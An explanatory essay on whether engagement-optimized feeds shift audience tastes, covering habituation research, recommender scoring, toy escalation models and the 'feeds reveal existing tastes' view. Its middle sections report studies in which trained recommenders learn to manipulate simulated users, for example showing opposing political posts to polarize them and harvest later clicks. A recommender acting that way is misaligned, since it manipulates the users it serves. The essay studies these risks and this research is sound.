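# Can content optimization change what audiences want through habituation and escalation?

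## Habituation, preference and engagement optimization

Engagement optimization means choosing content for the clicks, watch time, replies and return visits it is likely to produce. Social media feeds do this with recommender systems, which use records of past behavior to choose and order posts for each person. Developers can tune a chatbot on similar signals, such as ratings or how often users return. Habituation, a much older subject from psychology, is the weakening of a response to a repeated stimulus. Practically every organism shows it, including some with very primitive nervous systems.

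Habituation and engagement optimization together raise a worry about people who use feeds heavily. If viewers grow used to what they see, and the software keeps adjusting its choices to hold their attention, the content may become more intense over time, and viewers may come to want more intense content than they otherwise would have. This move toward more intense content of the same kind is usually called escalation. There is disagreement about whether optimization causes escalation, and whether it changes what people want or only what they are shown. Part of the disagreement comes from terms that several fields use differently, so it helps to define those first.

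### Habituation and its neighbors

A cat turns its head when a bell rings nearby, but as the bell is rung repeatedly, the cat turns less often and less far. If a mouse then runs past and the bell rings again, the cat may turn once more. Davis and Egger, in *Habituation and Sensitization in Vertebrates*, use this example to explain why fatigue cannot account for the decline. The bell still produces the same electrical activity at the first relay of the auditory system, and the muscles still work, since a different stimulus produces the full head turn. The change therefore occurs somewhere between that relay and the muscles, and it is specific to the bell.

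Richard Thompson and W. A. Spencer gave habituation its standard description in 1966, in a list of nine features that later researchers could check their results against. *Habituation revisited* (Rankin, Abrams and colleagues, 2009) changed only a few items in substance and added one on long-term habituation, where part of the decline persists for hours, days or weeks. Four features matter most for what follows. The response falls with repetition, usually fast at first and then more slowly. It recovers, at least partly, after a rest. It falls more for the repeated stimulus than for others. It also returns after something novel occurs, as with the mouse, an effect psychologists call dishabituation.

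Habituation also depends on the strength of the stimulus, which matters for escalation. Responses to weak stimuli fade quickly, responses to strong ones fade slowly, and responses to very strong ones may not fade at all. But this pattern depends on when the response is measured, so it may not be a reason for a feed to favor strong content. Davis and Egger describe experiments in which animals heard either strong or weak stimuli and then were all given the same test stimulus. Those that had heard the strong stimuli had lost more of their response. Groves and Thompson's 1970 theory explains the discrepancy. Novel and intense stimuli also cause sensitization, a rise in responsiveness that can hide habituation and may fade sooner. A viewer who still jumps at the tenth horror clip may therefore have habituated a good deal.

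Rewards also lose their effect with repetition. Lloyd, Medina and colleagues (2014), in *Habituation of reinforcer effectiveness*, point out that laboratory animals will work to switch on a light, but their effort declines within a session. Because the reward isn't food, a full stomach can't explain the decline. Lloyd and colleagues think most of the rewards that govern daily life, such as smiles and praise, are similarly weak and lose their effect quickly. The same is plausibly true of the small rewards in a feed.

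Emotional reactions to pictures follow a similar course. In *Letting Go of the Negative, Holding on to the Positive?*, Yartsev, John and Ayduk (2025) selected the images that had moved each of 104 people most, showed them each image ten times for five seconds, and asked how it made them feel after every showing. In this experiment and a second with 211 people, reactions to pleasant images faded faster than reactions to unpleasant ones. If the same holds on a feed, cheerful material will lose its effect sooner than alarming material, even if no one's tastes change.

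Desensitization is a weaker emotional or bodily reaction to a *kind* of content, such as violence, after much exposure to it. Habituation is partly specific to its stimulus, so habituation to one repeated picture may not extend to a whole kind of content. Desensitization is not always harmful. *Desensitization to Fear-Inducing COVID-19 Health News on Twitter* describes it as a way for people to function in circumstances that would otherwise overwhelm them, and cites an analysis in which Twitter users in a part of Mexico expressed less negative emotion as violence there rose. The evidence for desensitization to media violence is contested, and *Neuroimaging and behavioral evidence that violent video games exert no negative effect* reports one of the experiments that cast doubt on it.

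Satiation is a loss of interest after enough of something, which leads a person to stop or switch. Redden (2015), in *Desire over Time*, defines it more broadly as the drop in enjoyment with repeated consumption, which overlaps with habituation. Liking for a food can fall within a couple of minutes, too fast for digestion to explain, though people tend to attribute satiation to their bodies ("I'm full"). The speed of recovery varies. People who ate the same macaroni and cheese once a week for five weeks showed no satiation, while people who heard the chorus of their favorite song twenty times had hardly recovered three weeks later.

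In the study of drugs, tolerance means that a dose has less effect after repeated use. *The Neurobiology of Addiction* notes that users may then take more to try to regain the original effect. Most discussion of escalating content borrows this idea, but the analogy is loose because a video has no equivalent of a drug's dose in milligrams.

Repetition can also make people like a thing more. Researchers call this the mere exposure effect, and *Mere Exposure*, a review by the psychologist Robert Zajonc, reports it across cultures, species and many kinds of stimulus, even when people were unaware that they had encountered the stimulus before. Redden describes a case in which people ate an unfamiliar yogurt every day for a week, expecting to tire of it, and ended up liking it more. Across many experiments, liking typically rises with repetition and then falls. Whether repetition increases or decreases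 liking therefore depends on how familiar the thing was to begin with and how long the exposure continues.

### How an engagement-optimized feed works

X, formerly Twitter, published much of its recommendation code in 2023 and again in 2026, so its feed is the easiest to describe. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) describes the 2023 version. When a user opens the timeline, the software gathers about 1,500 candidate posts, roughly half from accounts the user follows. A simple model narrows the pool, and a neural network then estimates how likely the user is to like each remaining post, repost it, reply to it and so on. *Recommended Selves* (2026) compares such estimates to an actuary's, because they are based on how similar users have responded to similar posts.

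The software then adds the estimates into one score,

S = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … ,

where each p is the probability of one kind of response and each w is the weight that the platform gives it. In 2023 a reply counted 13.5, a repost 1.0 and a like 0.5. Suppose post A has a 10 percent chance of a like, 2 percent of a repost and 0.1 percent of a reply, while post B has 2, 0.5 and 1 percent. A scores 0.0835 and B scores 0.15, so B goes higher in the feed. In August 2026 X published new weights that cut the reply to 5.0. With the other two weights left as they were, A would score 0.075 and B 0.065, and the order would flip. Nothing about the user differs between the two cases. X's own notes on the 2026 code describe a newer prediction model, but the final score is still a weighted combination of predicted responses.

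The software logs how users respond to the posts it shows and uses the log to make later predictions. *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System* (2025) models this loop mathematically. For each simulated user, the recommender combines past likes for each piece of content with watch rate and a measure of how viral the piece is to set the probability of recommending it next. One parameter sets how closely recommendations follow this record. When it is near zero, recommendations are random. When it is large, the piece with the best record is recommended almost every time, which gives it more chances to improve that record. From the log alone, an engineer could not easily tell whether a user's taste had grown or the user had simply seen more of one thing.

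Systems also differ in how far ahead they optimize. Let x be the user's state, u the content shown and r(x, u) the resulting engagement. Short-horizon optimization takes x as given and chooses the u that maximizes r(x, u) for the next response only. Long-horizon optimization chooses a sequence of content to maximize r(x₁, u₁) + r(x₂, u₂) + …, the total engagement over many future steps. Earlier content can alter the user's later state, so changing the user is one way to raise this total.

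*Control Strategies for Recommendation Systems in Social Networks* (2024) models a recommender whose objective runs over an infinite horizon. Users hold opinions between 0 and 1, all of them receive the same item, and engagement becomes less likely as the squared distance between their opinions and the item grows. If two users hold opinions of 0.2 and 0.8, the best single item is at 0.5, and the squared distances add up to 0.18. If both users' opinions drifted to 0.5, that total would fall to zero. A long-horizon objective rewards causing this drift, while a short-horizon one does not, provided that content can move opinions and the later gain exceeds the engagement lost on the way.

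The X score, as Li and Gao describe it, is short-horizon because each term predicts a response to the current post. Such a system may still be harmful, since it may change its users as a side effect, and later training will then fit the changed users.

### Behavior, liking, wanting and preference

Suppose an office manager puts a tin of biscuits beside the coffee machine, and a year later an employee who used to eat none eats three a day. Her *behavior* has changed, perhaps only because the tin is there. Her *liking* is the pleasure a biscuit gives her, which may well have dropped since the first week. Her *wanting* is the pull she feels toward the tin at three o'clock, which may have grown even though the biscuits taste no better. Her *preference* is what she would choose from a fixed set of options. It has shifted if she would have chosen an apple over a biscuit a year ago and now chooses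 the biscuit, but not if she still takes the apple whenever there is one, however many biscuits she eats.

The distinction between liking and wanting comes from brain research. *Predicting Behavior With Implicit Measures* explains that the two normally rise and fall together but depend on different brain systems, so one can change without the other, most clearly in addiction. In *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge argue that repeated drug use increases wanting but not liking. They add that there is little evidence that liking for the drug usually declines. This matters for feeds because it describes how people could seek more and more of something without enjoying it less. Tolerance, in which people seek more to regain the initial effect, is only one possible mechanism for escalation.

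Preferences are hard to infer from choices because satiety and cravings also affect what people choose. Someone who has just eaten six biscuits will take an apple instead of another biscuit, and someone with a craving will take the biscuit, even if their underlying taste hasn't changed. Researchers have built formal models to separate these influences.

### The chain behind the worry

In its full form the worry is a chain of four claims:

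1. Exposure dulls the response to content.
2. People with a dulled response seek stronger content and do not simply leave.
3. The system's training favors supplying that stronger content.
4. The change lasts, and it is a change in the person.

Research on habituation most directly supports the claim about dulling when the same stimulus is repeated. A feed seldom shows the same clip twice, so how well the claim applies to feeds depends largely on how far the dulling spreads from one clip to similar ones.

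It is much less certain that people then look for something stronger. Satiation should lead them to stop or switch. *Habituation effect in social networks* lists habituation among the main reasons why web users stop noticing banner advertisements and click on them less, which is a form of disengagement. Variety is also an easier remedy for boredom than intensity. Redden reports that adding variety to a four-course meal raised the amount people ate by over 40 percent, and a feed could keep its users in the same way by mixing subjects.

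The score in the X example has no term for intensity. More intense posts rank higher only if the model predicts more responses to them, and under a long-horizon objective they would rank lower if they later drove people away.

One of the defining signs of habituation is that the response recovers after rest, which challenges the claim that the change lasts. *Context-Specific Habituation* (Dissegna, Turatto and Chiandetti, 2021) reviews evidence that habituation can also be specific to the context in which it arose. A person who scrolls past gore on a phone without reacting might react normally to it elsewhere.

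Researchers hold roughly three views on the question. Some think optimization changes what people want. They can cite work by Gediminas Adomavicius and colleagues, reviewed by Li and Gao, in which recommendations shifted consumers' own ratings toward the system's predictions. Others think feeds mostly reveal tastes people already had, which is consistent with the finding by Brendan Nyhan and colleagues that reducing like-minded content on Facebook did not measurably change users' attitudes. A third group thinks habits and cravings change more than tastes do, so people respond on impulse to things they would not choose on reflection.

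## The view that optimization changes what people want

The best-known version of this view comes from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. In the 2019 book *Human Compatible*, Russell considers a feed whose software maximizes the chance that users will click. Russell thinks the software would do better to "change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable" than to show people what they already like, because predictable people click more often on what it selects. Russell adds that people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable, so the software would push people toward the extremes even though it has no political aims and nobody designed it to.

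Russell (2023) made the same case to a US Senate subcommittee in *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell*. He supported it with theoretical analysis and simulation, and appealed to common sense for the link between extreme views and predictability. In a later Senate statement, he repeated the claim that feeds gradually turn people into "more predictable consumers of content".

This is mainly a claim about predictability. It gives a reason to expect feeds to change people's tastes, but it implies that tastes become more extreme only on the assumption that extreme tastes are easier to predict. If mild tastes were easier to predict, the same reasoning would imply that feeds make tastes milder.

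Optimization could change what people want in two ways. In the first, the system optimizes only for the user's next response and adjusts its content as the user adapts. In the second, training on long-run engagement rewards the system for changing the user. Russell has the second in mind, but the first could happen with simpler software.

### A feed that only follows the user

A toy model shows how the first route would work. It is an illustration, and its numbers do not come from any real feed. Give every piece of content an intensity, and give the user an adaptation level, meaning the intensity that now feels ordinary. Suppose engagement peaks when content is 2 above that level, and suppose each item moves the level half the way toward the intensity just shown. If a is the adaptation level and x the intensity the feed shows, then

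x = a + 2, and the next a = a + ½(x − a) = a + 1.

A user who starts at 0 sees content of intensity 2, which raises their level to 1. The most engaging item is now 3, which raises their level to 2, and the feed goes on to show 4, 5 and so on without limit. At each step, the system only chooses the most engaging next item. The change doesn't increase engagement, since the user is as engaged by intensity 5 now as they were by intensity 2 at the start. But their preference has shifted in the strict sense, because given a choice between intensities 2 and 5, they would have chosen 2 at the start and would choose 5 three items later.

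Habituation partly fades with rest, so the model should allow for some recovery. If the user loses a fifth of the adaptation between steps, the next adaptation level is 0.8(a + 1). The feed then shows 2, 2.8, 3.44 and 3.95, and intensity levels off at 6. At that point, the adaptation level rises from 4 to 5 with each item and falls back to 4 before the next one. The ceiling on intensity depends heavily on the rate of recovery. It is 3 if the user loses half the adaptation between steps, and 11 if the user loses a tenth. The shift is also temporary, since the adaptation level falls from 4 to below 0.5 within ten steps if the user stops using the feed.

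The model assumes that people engage most with content somewhat stronger than they are used to, which many critics would dispute. If engagement peaked at the intensity they are used to, intensity would never change. The model also assumes that content varies only in intensity, although a real feed can relieve boredom by changing the subject, and that stronger content is always available. Most importantly, it assumes that the user never leaves.

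Platforms have some evidence about whether users leave. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) collects what 26 workshop participants from 15 platforms and four universities knew about the long-run effects of product changes. Facebook used fewer of its quality terms when ranking posts for a random group of users, and dropping the terms aimed at clickbait and ad farms had the biggest effect. After a month these users were more active, with impressions up by about 0.4 percent, but after two years they were less active than other users. YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5 percent after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and risen above that of a comparison group.

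These cases are only suggestive, because clickbait differs from intense content. They do show that a feed can gain engagement at first and lose it later, and a system that optimizes the next response would not account for the later loss. But the participants thought such reversals were rare and, apart from changes to content quality, occurred mostly with pricing and in games monetized too aggressively. Usually a change that raises engagement in the short run also raises it in the long run, so escalation that people tolerate remains possible.

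Users might also resist. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems*, modeled people who become less likely to click when their opinion drifts too far from where it began. If the recommendations and the opinions of the people around them stay far enough from their starting opinion, their clicking falls toward zero and the feed stops influencing them directly. But such users have to notice the drift, and each step in the toy model is small.

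### Training that rewards changing the user

The second route depends on a long-horizon objective. Such an objective can reward a system for making its users easier to satisfy, as in the earlier example of two users whose opinions drift together.

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (2020), Krueger, Maharaj and Leike tested how such a strategy might emerge. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that a learning system causes in its own input data. A recommender can cause one by changing who uses it or what its existing users want. Either change can make predictions more accurate without any improvement in the predictor.

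Krueger and colleagues asked whether a system meant to maximize only its immediate reward could still end up exploiting such shifts. In one test, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting adds half a point to the current round's reward but takes a full point from the next. An agent that counts only the current reward should therefore defect every time, and ordinary learners almost always did. They then added population-based training, which runs many learners at once and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the agents often cooperated, even though each learner still counted only the current reward. Learners that happened to cooperate scored better and so were more likely to be copied. Even without population-based training, a standard algorithm called Q-learning cooperated about 80 to 90 percent of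 the time in three of five runs.

Krueger and colleagues also built a toy news recommender. At each step the system picks a type of article for the top slot and a simulated user clicks on something. Users whose interests match the top article become more likely to come back. Seeing a topic always increases a user's interest in it, so drift was certain and the experiment could only test whether the training method made it worse. Over 20 trials, population-based training made users' interests drift faster and further. It also changed the mix of users faster, and a single type of user typically took over within a few hundred steps. When learners of equal accuracy were compared, the extra drift appeared only above about 60 percent accuracy, so the problem may grow as systems improve. The researchers tried moving learners between copies of the environment so that none could benefit from its own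 earlier influence. This worked in the prisoner's dilemma but not in the news recommender.

In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021, revised 2023) studied a system with an explicitly long horizon. It is trained by reinforcement learning, which uses trial and error to maximize total reward over time. The system shows a simulated user 30 political posts, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A "strong left" user starts with a 0.4 chance of clicking on a left-wing post and a 0.1 chance of clicking on a centrist or a right-wing one. In the simulation, posts from the opposing side make users more likely to click on their own side's posts, up to a probability of 0.75. They based this effect, in much simplified form, on research by Christopher Bail and colleagues on exposure to opposing views.

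A rough calculation shows why it matters how far ahead a system looks. A system that looks one step ahead would show this user only left-wing posts and could expect 12 clicks from 30 posts. Suppose instead that eight right-wing posts were enough to raise the user's chance of clicking a left-wing post to its ceiling. Those eight would bring 0.8 clicks and the remaining 22 left-wing posts would bring 16.5, for a total of 17.3. A system would choose to annoy the user first only if it counted the later clicks.

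The trained system behaved much like this. With left-wing users, it used roughly the first quarter of the posts to learn their preferences, then showed mainly right-wing posts in the second quarter. In the second half it showed mainly left-wing posts, which these users now clicked on more. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It did not use this strategy on the centrist, since opposing posts could not polarize a centrist in this simulation. The same pattern appeared with users it had not been trained on.

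A crude comparison policy, which recommended at random for the first third and then stuck with the best-performing source, earned a similar total reward. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying, because training kept settling on manipulation when a milder policy would have done about as well. But it also suggests that deliberate manipulation gained the system little, even in a world designed to make it possible. (The random phase includes about three opposing posts, so the milder policy polarizes users somewhat too.)

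Carroll, Dragan and colleagues found a related effect in simulation in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022). A reinforcement learning system drew users' preferences toward a single point more strongly than a short-horizon system did.

The researchers assumed in each of these simulations that content would change users, so the results are evidence about training methods and much less about how easily real people change. A laboratory experiment gives some direct evidence on people. *Inferring trust in recommendation systems from brain, behavioural, and physiological data* (2025) reports that a music recommender's cues shifted how people rated songs they already liked or disliked, and that "dislike" cues lowered ratings more when people trusted the system. People gave these ratings just after hearing each song, so the ratings do not show a lasting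 change of taste.

### What deployed recommenders optimize

*RecoMind* (2025) describes traditional recommenders as typically greedy, meaning that they optimize only for the immediate step. Papers from 2025 and 2026 show large platforms adding longer-term goals, though mostly without training a system to plan ahead.

Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, openly uses reinforcement learning. The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) calls time spent in the app the most important metric, and one version of the training computes its rewards mainly from how long videos play. For an earlier version of the system, the *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) credits training on a different reward, called P-Score, with raising time in the main app by 0.26 percent. *PIT* (2026), which covers a later Kuaishou system, adds a seven-day measure of retention. However, reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily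 optimize over a long horizon, since a reward for how long someone plays the recommended video scores only the current response.

Spotify's podcast ranking takes longer-term listening into account. *Impatient Bandits* (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues, 2025) describes a score that multiplies the chance that a user tries a show when it appears by the number of days they would then be expected to listen over the next 60. A show with a 10 percent chance and 3 expected days scores 0.3, and one with a 5 percent chance and 10 expected days scores 0.5, so the second ranks higher. The stated aim is to help people form "item-level listening habits". In a live test, a faster way of estimating expected listening days raised active days per recommendation of recently released shows by over 50 percent. Recommendations for both groups in the test were ranked toward the same goal, so the gain shows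 that Spotify got better at finding shows people stick with, not that listeners' tastes changed.

Pinterest comes closest to rewarding a change in the user. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, 2026) starts from an ideal objective that adds up a user's future returns to the site, but sets it aside because return visits are rare, come late and are hard to credit to any one recommendation. The system instead rewards early signs of a return, such as saves and downloads later in the same session. This raised the number of sessions with a meaningful action by 0.36 percent. The system also rewards engagement with items unlike any of the user's established interests, on the theory that people stay longer if they find new uses for the site. This raised the share of weekly users with two or more such uses by 0.18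 percent. Pinterest is deliberately optimizing for wider interests, but the result doesn't show whether users developed new tastes or discovered existing ones, and broadening interests is different from intensifying them.

Netflix also uses proxies for long-term satisfaction. *GenRec* (2026) describes giving more weight in training to the kinds of engagement that predict it, which the paper says is easier to deploy and maintain than full reinforcement learning. *LIGE-GR* (2026) reports a seven-day test on Instagram Reels, with about 3 percent of users in each group, in which the software ranked whole lists of videos and added an estimate of future value. All four reported metrics improved. A comparison of the lists found 1.65 percent less content on topics matched to users' known interests, so here too, accounting for future value coincided with more exploration.

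These systems reward habits and return visits, which creates some incentive to favor content that changes people. But few of them, as described, choose a sequence of content for its effect on the user. The way companies test changes also limits the reward for slow influence. Sigerson and colleagues report that typical experiments last between three days and three months, and that companies extrapolate from the results. If a change in taste took a year to raise engagement, most tests would end too early to measure the increase.

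A ranker that predicts only the next response can still be part of a process that selects for long-run results. Wang and colleagues tune the weights in Pinterest's ranking score outside the model, and choose the ones that improve retention without hurting immediate engagement. In experiments by Krueger and colleagues, a similar outer layer, population-based training, selected between learners and produced forward-looking behavior that no single learner was trained for. The resemblance is limited, since population-based training copies entire models, while Pinterest adjusts a set of weights.

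### Whether an incentive becomes a strategy

*Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing*, a 2021 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes Russell's passage and objects that an incentive to change users does not show that any system has found a way to do it. According to the post, a sufficiently sophisticated system would change its users, but current ones probably do not, because making people more predictable is hard and the gain would probably be lost in noise or be much smaller than the gain from showing people what they already like. The post adds that introducing someone to a new YouTube channel can raise later clicks without changing that person's preferences.

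The researchers on the other side had already allowed for much of this. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive for a behavior *present* if the behavior would improve performance, *revealed* if the learner would learn it given enough capacity and training, and *pursued* if the learner actually does it. Kasirzadeh and Evans distinguish between user tampering that a system could learn and tampering that it exploits. A system exploits tampering if its recommendations differ from those the same training would have produced in a world where recommendations had no effect on preferences.

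By these standards, an incentive is plausibly present wherever a platform rewards return visits and content can change people. It is uncertain whether current training methods reveal it, and the platform papers do not show that any system responds to it. The reported gains are small, which fits the forum post's doubts. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that when YouTube tested reinforcement learning live, watch time changed by less than 1 percent. But these tests measured engagement, not preferences, and a gain of 0.3 percent could come from better matching or from changed users.

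A company also can't run the comparison that Kasirzadeh and Evans define, because it can't switch off the effect of recommendations on real people. It could randomize users between short-horizon and long-horizon systems and later offer both groups the same choices. Even then, a lasting change in what the feed shows may not reflect a change in what users want. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes how a temporary campaign that shows people more of some category can have lasting effects, because their responses update the recommender's estimate of what they like. The feed keeps showing more of the category after the campaign ends, even if users' preferences haven't changed. Russell told the Senate that platform secrecy makes large-scale experiments on such questions impossible. That would explain a lack of direct evidence, but it isn't evidence that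 optimization changes what people want.

The objection does not apply to the first route. In the toy model, the system does not need to find a strategy, because it leads an adapting user to stronger content even if it only ever predicts the next response. A critic who rejects this route has to deny either that people seek stronger content as they adapt or that they keep using a feed that supplies it.

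## The view that feeds uncover tastes people already had

People who watch more intense content every month may have liked it just as much from the start. They may have only recently found a supply of it, or the feed's recommendations may have taken a while to match their tastes. If one of these explanations is usually right, most apparent changes in taste come from people getting more of what they already liked.

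### Stable tastes and accumulated experience

Economists had a similar theory long before feeds existed. In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, Stigler and Becker (1977) proposed treating tastes as stable and much the same from person to person, and explaining changes in behavior by changes in prices and incomes. They conceded that nobody could prove this directly, and asked readers to judge it by how much behavior it explained.

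Their hardest cases are things that people consume more of the more they have had. The economist Alfred Marshall had observed that hearing good music tends to strengthen a person's taste for it. Stigler and Becker answer that the listener wants musical appreciation, which takes both time and skill to produce. In symbols,

M = M(t, S),

where M is appreciation, t is time spent listening and S is a stock of "consumption capital" that grows with past listening. As S grows, an hour yields more appreciation, so each unit of appreciation costs less time. The listener consumes more of it, as people do with most things that become cheaper, while their taste for appreciation stays the same.

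With heroin, by contrast, each use runs down the stock, so later doses produce less euphoria. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a dose yields 10 units of euphoria at first and only 5 later. Each unit then costs twice as much. If the user cuts back on euphoria only a little, from 10 units to 8, they need 1.6 doses instead of one. Heroin use rises by 60 percent even though euphoria falls by a fifth. Stigler and Becker can therefore describe escalation through tolerance without any change in the taste for euphoria.

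Stigler and Becker hold that advertising supplies knowledge, "real or fancied", about what a product will do for the buyer, whereas John Kenneth Galbraith had argued that it creates wants. On Stigler and Becker's account, a feed that shows someone their first boxing clip informs them about boxing clips without changing their tastes. Becker later extended the approach to peer pressure and habit in *Accounting for Tastes* (1996).

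### Supply and demand for extreme content

Munger and Phillips (2022) make a similar argument about far-right video in *Right-Wing YouTube*. They argue that an audience for it may have existed before the videos did, among people who were out of work, isolated or alienated from mainstream media. YouTube made the videos easy to produce, since one person with a webcam can make an hour of video in an hour and live on viewers' donations. People who had settled for milder material could then switch to something closer to their own views.

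Munger and Phillips tracked 35 right-wing YouTube channels and sorted them into conservatives, an openly white nationalist "Alt-Right" and an "Alt-Lite" in between. Views of the two more extreme groups' videos fell steeply from the middle of 2017, even though those groups were uploading more and YouTube did not start demoting far-right content until January 2019. Views of the conservative channels' videos kept growing or leveled off. Munger and Phillips suggest that many early viewers of the fringe channels were conservatives who had found nothing closer to their own politics, and who left when something closer appeared.

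This does not fit well with a simple account of escalation, in which people who have moved on to stronger content should find milder content dull. But total views do not track individual viewers. The totals would look the same if casual viewers left while a committed core became more extreme, and comments per view on the fringe channels did hold up, which is consistent with that possibility. Munger and Phillips call their explanation a hypothesis and accept that far-right videos may radicalize some of their keenest viewers.

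In a study of individual users, Manoel Horta Ribeiro and colleagues found that many people who commented on Alt-Right videos had earlier commented on milder channels. They took this as a sign of radicalization, but the same pattern would appear if people were gradually finding content that had always suited them. Horta Ribeiro (2019) agreed, in comments on a draft of Munger and Phillips's paper, that it touched on a key issue.

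*The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems* (2023) uses a simulation to explain why people might not watch more extreme content even if a recommender favors it. Someone who blindly followed the recommendations would end up at niche content, but most simulated users get little value from it and skip it. The simulation includes no process that changes tastes, so it shows that the supply-and-demand account is coherent, but not whether real tastes stay the same.

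*The YouTube Apparatus* (Munger, 2024) gives a later version of this account that relies less on viewers discovering what they already wanted. Creators adapt to their views, likes and comments, and Munger describes audiences and creators as radicalizing each other. In this version, viewers' demand still drives the process, but what they watch also shapes that demand.

### The record of past alarms

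People who doubt that feeds change tastes can also point to earlier fears about new media. In 1941 the pediatrician Mary Preston reported that more than half of the hundreds of children she had studied were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and at the movies. She compared their habit to a chronic alcoholic's drinking. In *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*, Orben (2020) finds nearly identical fears about comic books, television, video games and social media. Orben argues that each time, politicians hand the problem to researchers, who start from scratch and make slow progress until a newer technology takes over the public's attention.

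Markey and Ferguson (2017), in *Teaching Us to Fear*, propose that a panic differs from a real danger in that the extreme claims come before the data. With smoking and climate change, they say, evidence accumulated first and gradually won over a skeptical public. With violent video games, politicians raised the alarm when there was little research, and the number of published articles rose by nearly 300 percent after the 1999 shooting at Columbine High School. Ferguson and Faye (2018), in *A History of Panic Over Entertainment Technology*, mention one extreme comparison, from a British newspaper that likened playing video games to using heroin.

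Munger makes the same complaint about YouTube. He traces much of the interest in its "rabbit hole" to a 2018 newspaper column by the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci, who noticed that videos about vegetarianism led to videos about veganism, and videos about jogging to videos about ultramarathons. Munger suspects the idea caught on because it implied that changing the algorithm would be an easy remedy. Russell's argument fits the pattern too, because it rested on theory and simulation before there was much direct evidence about users.

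The poor record of past alarms is a good reason to ask for evidence, but an early alarm can still be right. Orben's history is not proof that the earlier fears were false, since in these cases people moved on without the evidence settling the matter. The comparison with radio is also weakest on the main worry, that a feed adjusts to each user, because a radio serial was the same for every listener. A real harm can also go undetected while research is slow. Orben cites David Collingridge's warning that by the time a technology's unwanted effects are apparent, it may be too entrenched to control easily.

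### Why viewing records cannot settle it

Viewing records alone cannot show whether people's tastes have changed. In an invented example, a feed usually plays one clip after another, and Ana watches whatever comes on. Sometimes it shows her an intense clip and a mild clip side by side, and she picks the intense one 60 percent of the time. In January the feed has little data on her, and 10 percent of the clips it plays are intense. It adjusts to her choices, and by June the share is 60 percent. Her viewing has changed, but her taste has not, because she still picks the intense clip 60 percent of the time when offered both.

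Ben's viewing history is identical to Ana's, but he picked the intense clip only 10 percent of the time in January and picks it 60 percent of the time by June. His preference has shifted while hers has not, and no one could see that difference from their viewing histories alone.

The platform could look at the side-by-side choices instead, but those can also mislead because the clips on offer change. Suppose half of the intense clips Ana saw in January were true crime, which she picks over a mild clip 80 percent of the time, and half were horror, which she picks 40 percent of the time. On average, she picked the intense clip 60 percent of the time. Once the feed stops showing her horror, that rises to 80 percent. Her appetite for intensity appears to have grown, but the increase comes only from the feed choosing clips that suit her better.

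James Heckman's work on repeated choices describes a general form of this problem. When people repeat a choice, the first choice may have caused the second, or both may reflect a stable difference between those people and others. Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2026) discuss the problem in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, a study of two million Netflix users. They compared how likely people were to watch a title recommended to them with how likely an average user would be to watch it without a recommendation. They estimate that 51.3 percent of the gap arose because the people who got the recommendation were more likely to watch the title anyway, and 41.9 percent because they responded more strongly to the recommendation than an average user would. The remaining 6.8 percent was the effect that a recommendation has on the average user.

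These figures suggest that Netflix's recommendations work mainly by finding the right audience. They do not show where that audience's tastes came from, and earlier recommendations could have helped form them.

Research on YouTube has similar limits. *Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube* (2020) lists patterns that would suggest the recommender leads people to radical videos, such as these videos becoming more frequent toward the end of long sessions, but notes that no single analysis in the paper could establish or rule out a causal effect.

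### What the view predicts

The discovery view makes predictions that better evidence could test. If months of use improve the feed's predictions but don't change people's tastes, people should make the same choices from the same menu before and after, as Ana does. If the feed stops showing them something they like, they should go looking for it. Switching personalization off should change what they see, and perhaps how long they stay, but have little effect on what they want.

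Some findings fit this view. In *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, Kalra (2025) reports that users in India sought out hateful posts that a randomized feed withheld, and that their political attitudes did not measurably change. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2023) found that relying only on recommendations led to less partisan viewing than users' own choices did.

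But a feed that had changed someone's tastes over several years could produce similar results. That person would also look for the missing content, and a short period without personalization might not undo the change. Comparing choices from the same menu is a better test, as long as the first comparison comes before the feed has had much time to affect tastes.

### Whether discovery differs from change

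The same-menu test works well for Ana because the software discovered her tastes. It is harder to interpret when users discover their own tastes. Someone who has never seen footage of climbing without ropes might ignore it in January and choose it eagerly in June. A defender of the discovery view would say the taste was there all along. Critics reply that people cannot have settled tastes for things they have never encountered.

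*How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried* (2026) gives some support to both sides. In its model, consumers have true preferences but must estimate them from what they have consumed, so experience can bring their choices closer to what they value. But they learn most from trying goods one at a time. If two goods always come together, consumers can't easily tell which one they enjoy, and a provider can use such bundles to preserve a mistaken belief or make it worse. For example, a feed that always set political clips to exciting music might convince a viewer that they enjoyed politics.

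Another reply is that "stable tastes plus accumulated experience" is just another name for changing tastes. According to an article in Mises Daily, an economics publication, Stigler and Becker define changes in taste "out of existence" by renaming them consumption capital. In discussing advertising, Stigler and Becker had insisted that their approach was more than a change of language because it led to different predictions. They made a similar claim about heroin, arguing that use grows because demand for euphoria was insensitive to price to begin with, whereas the usual view is that addiction makes users insensitive to price.

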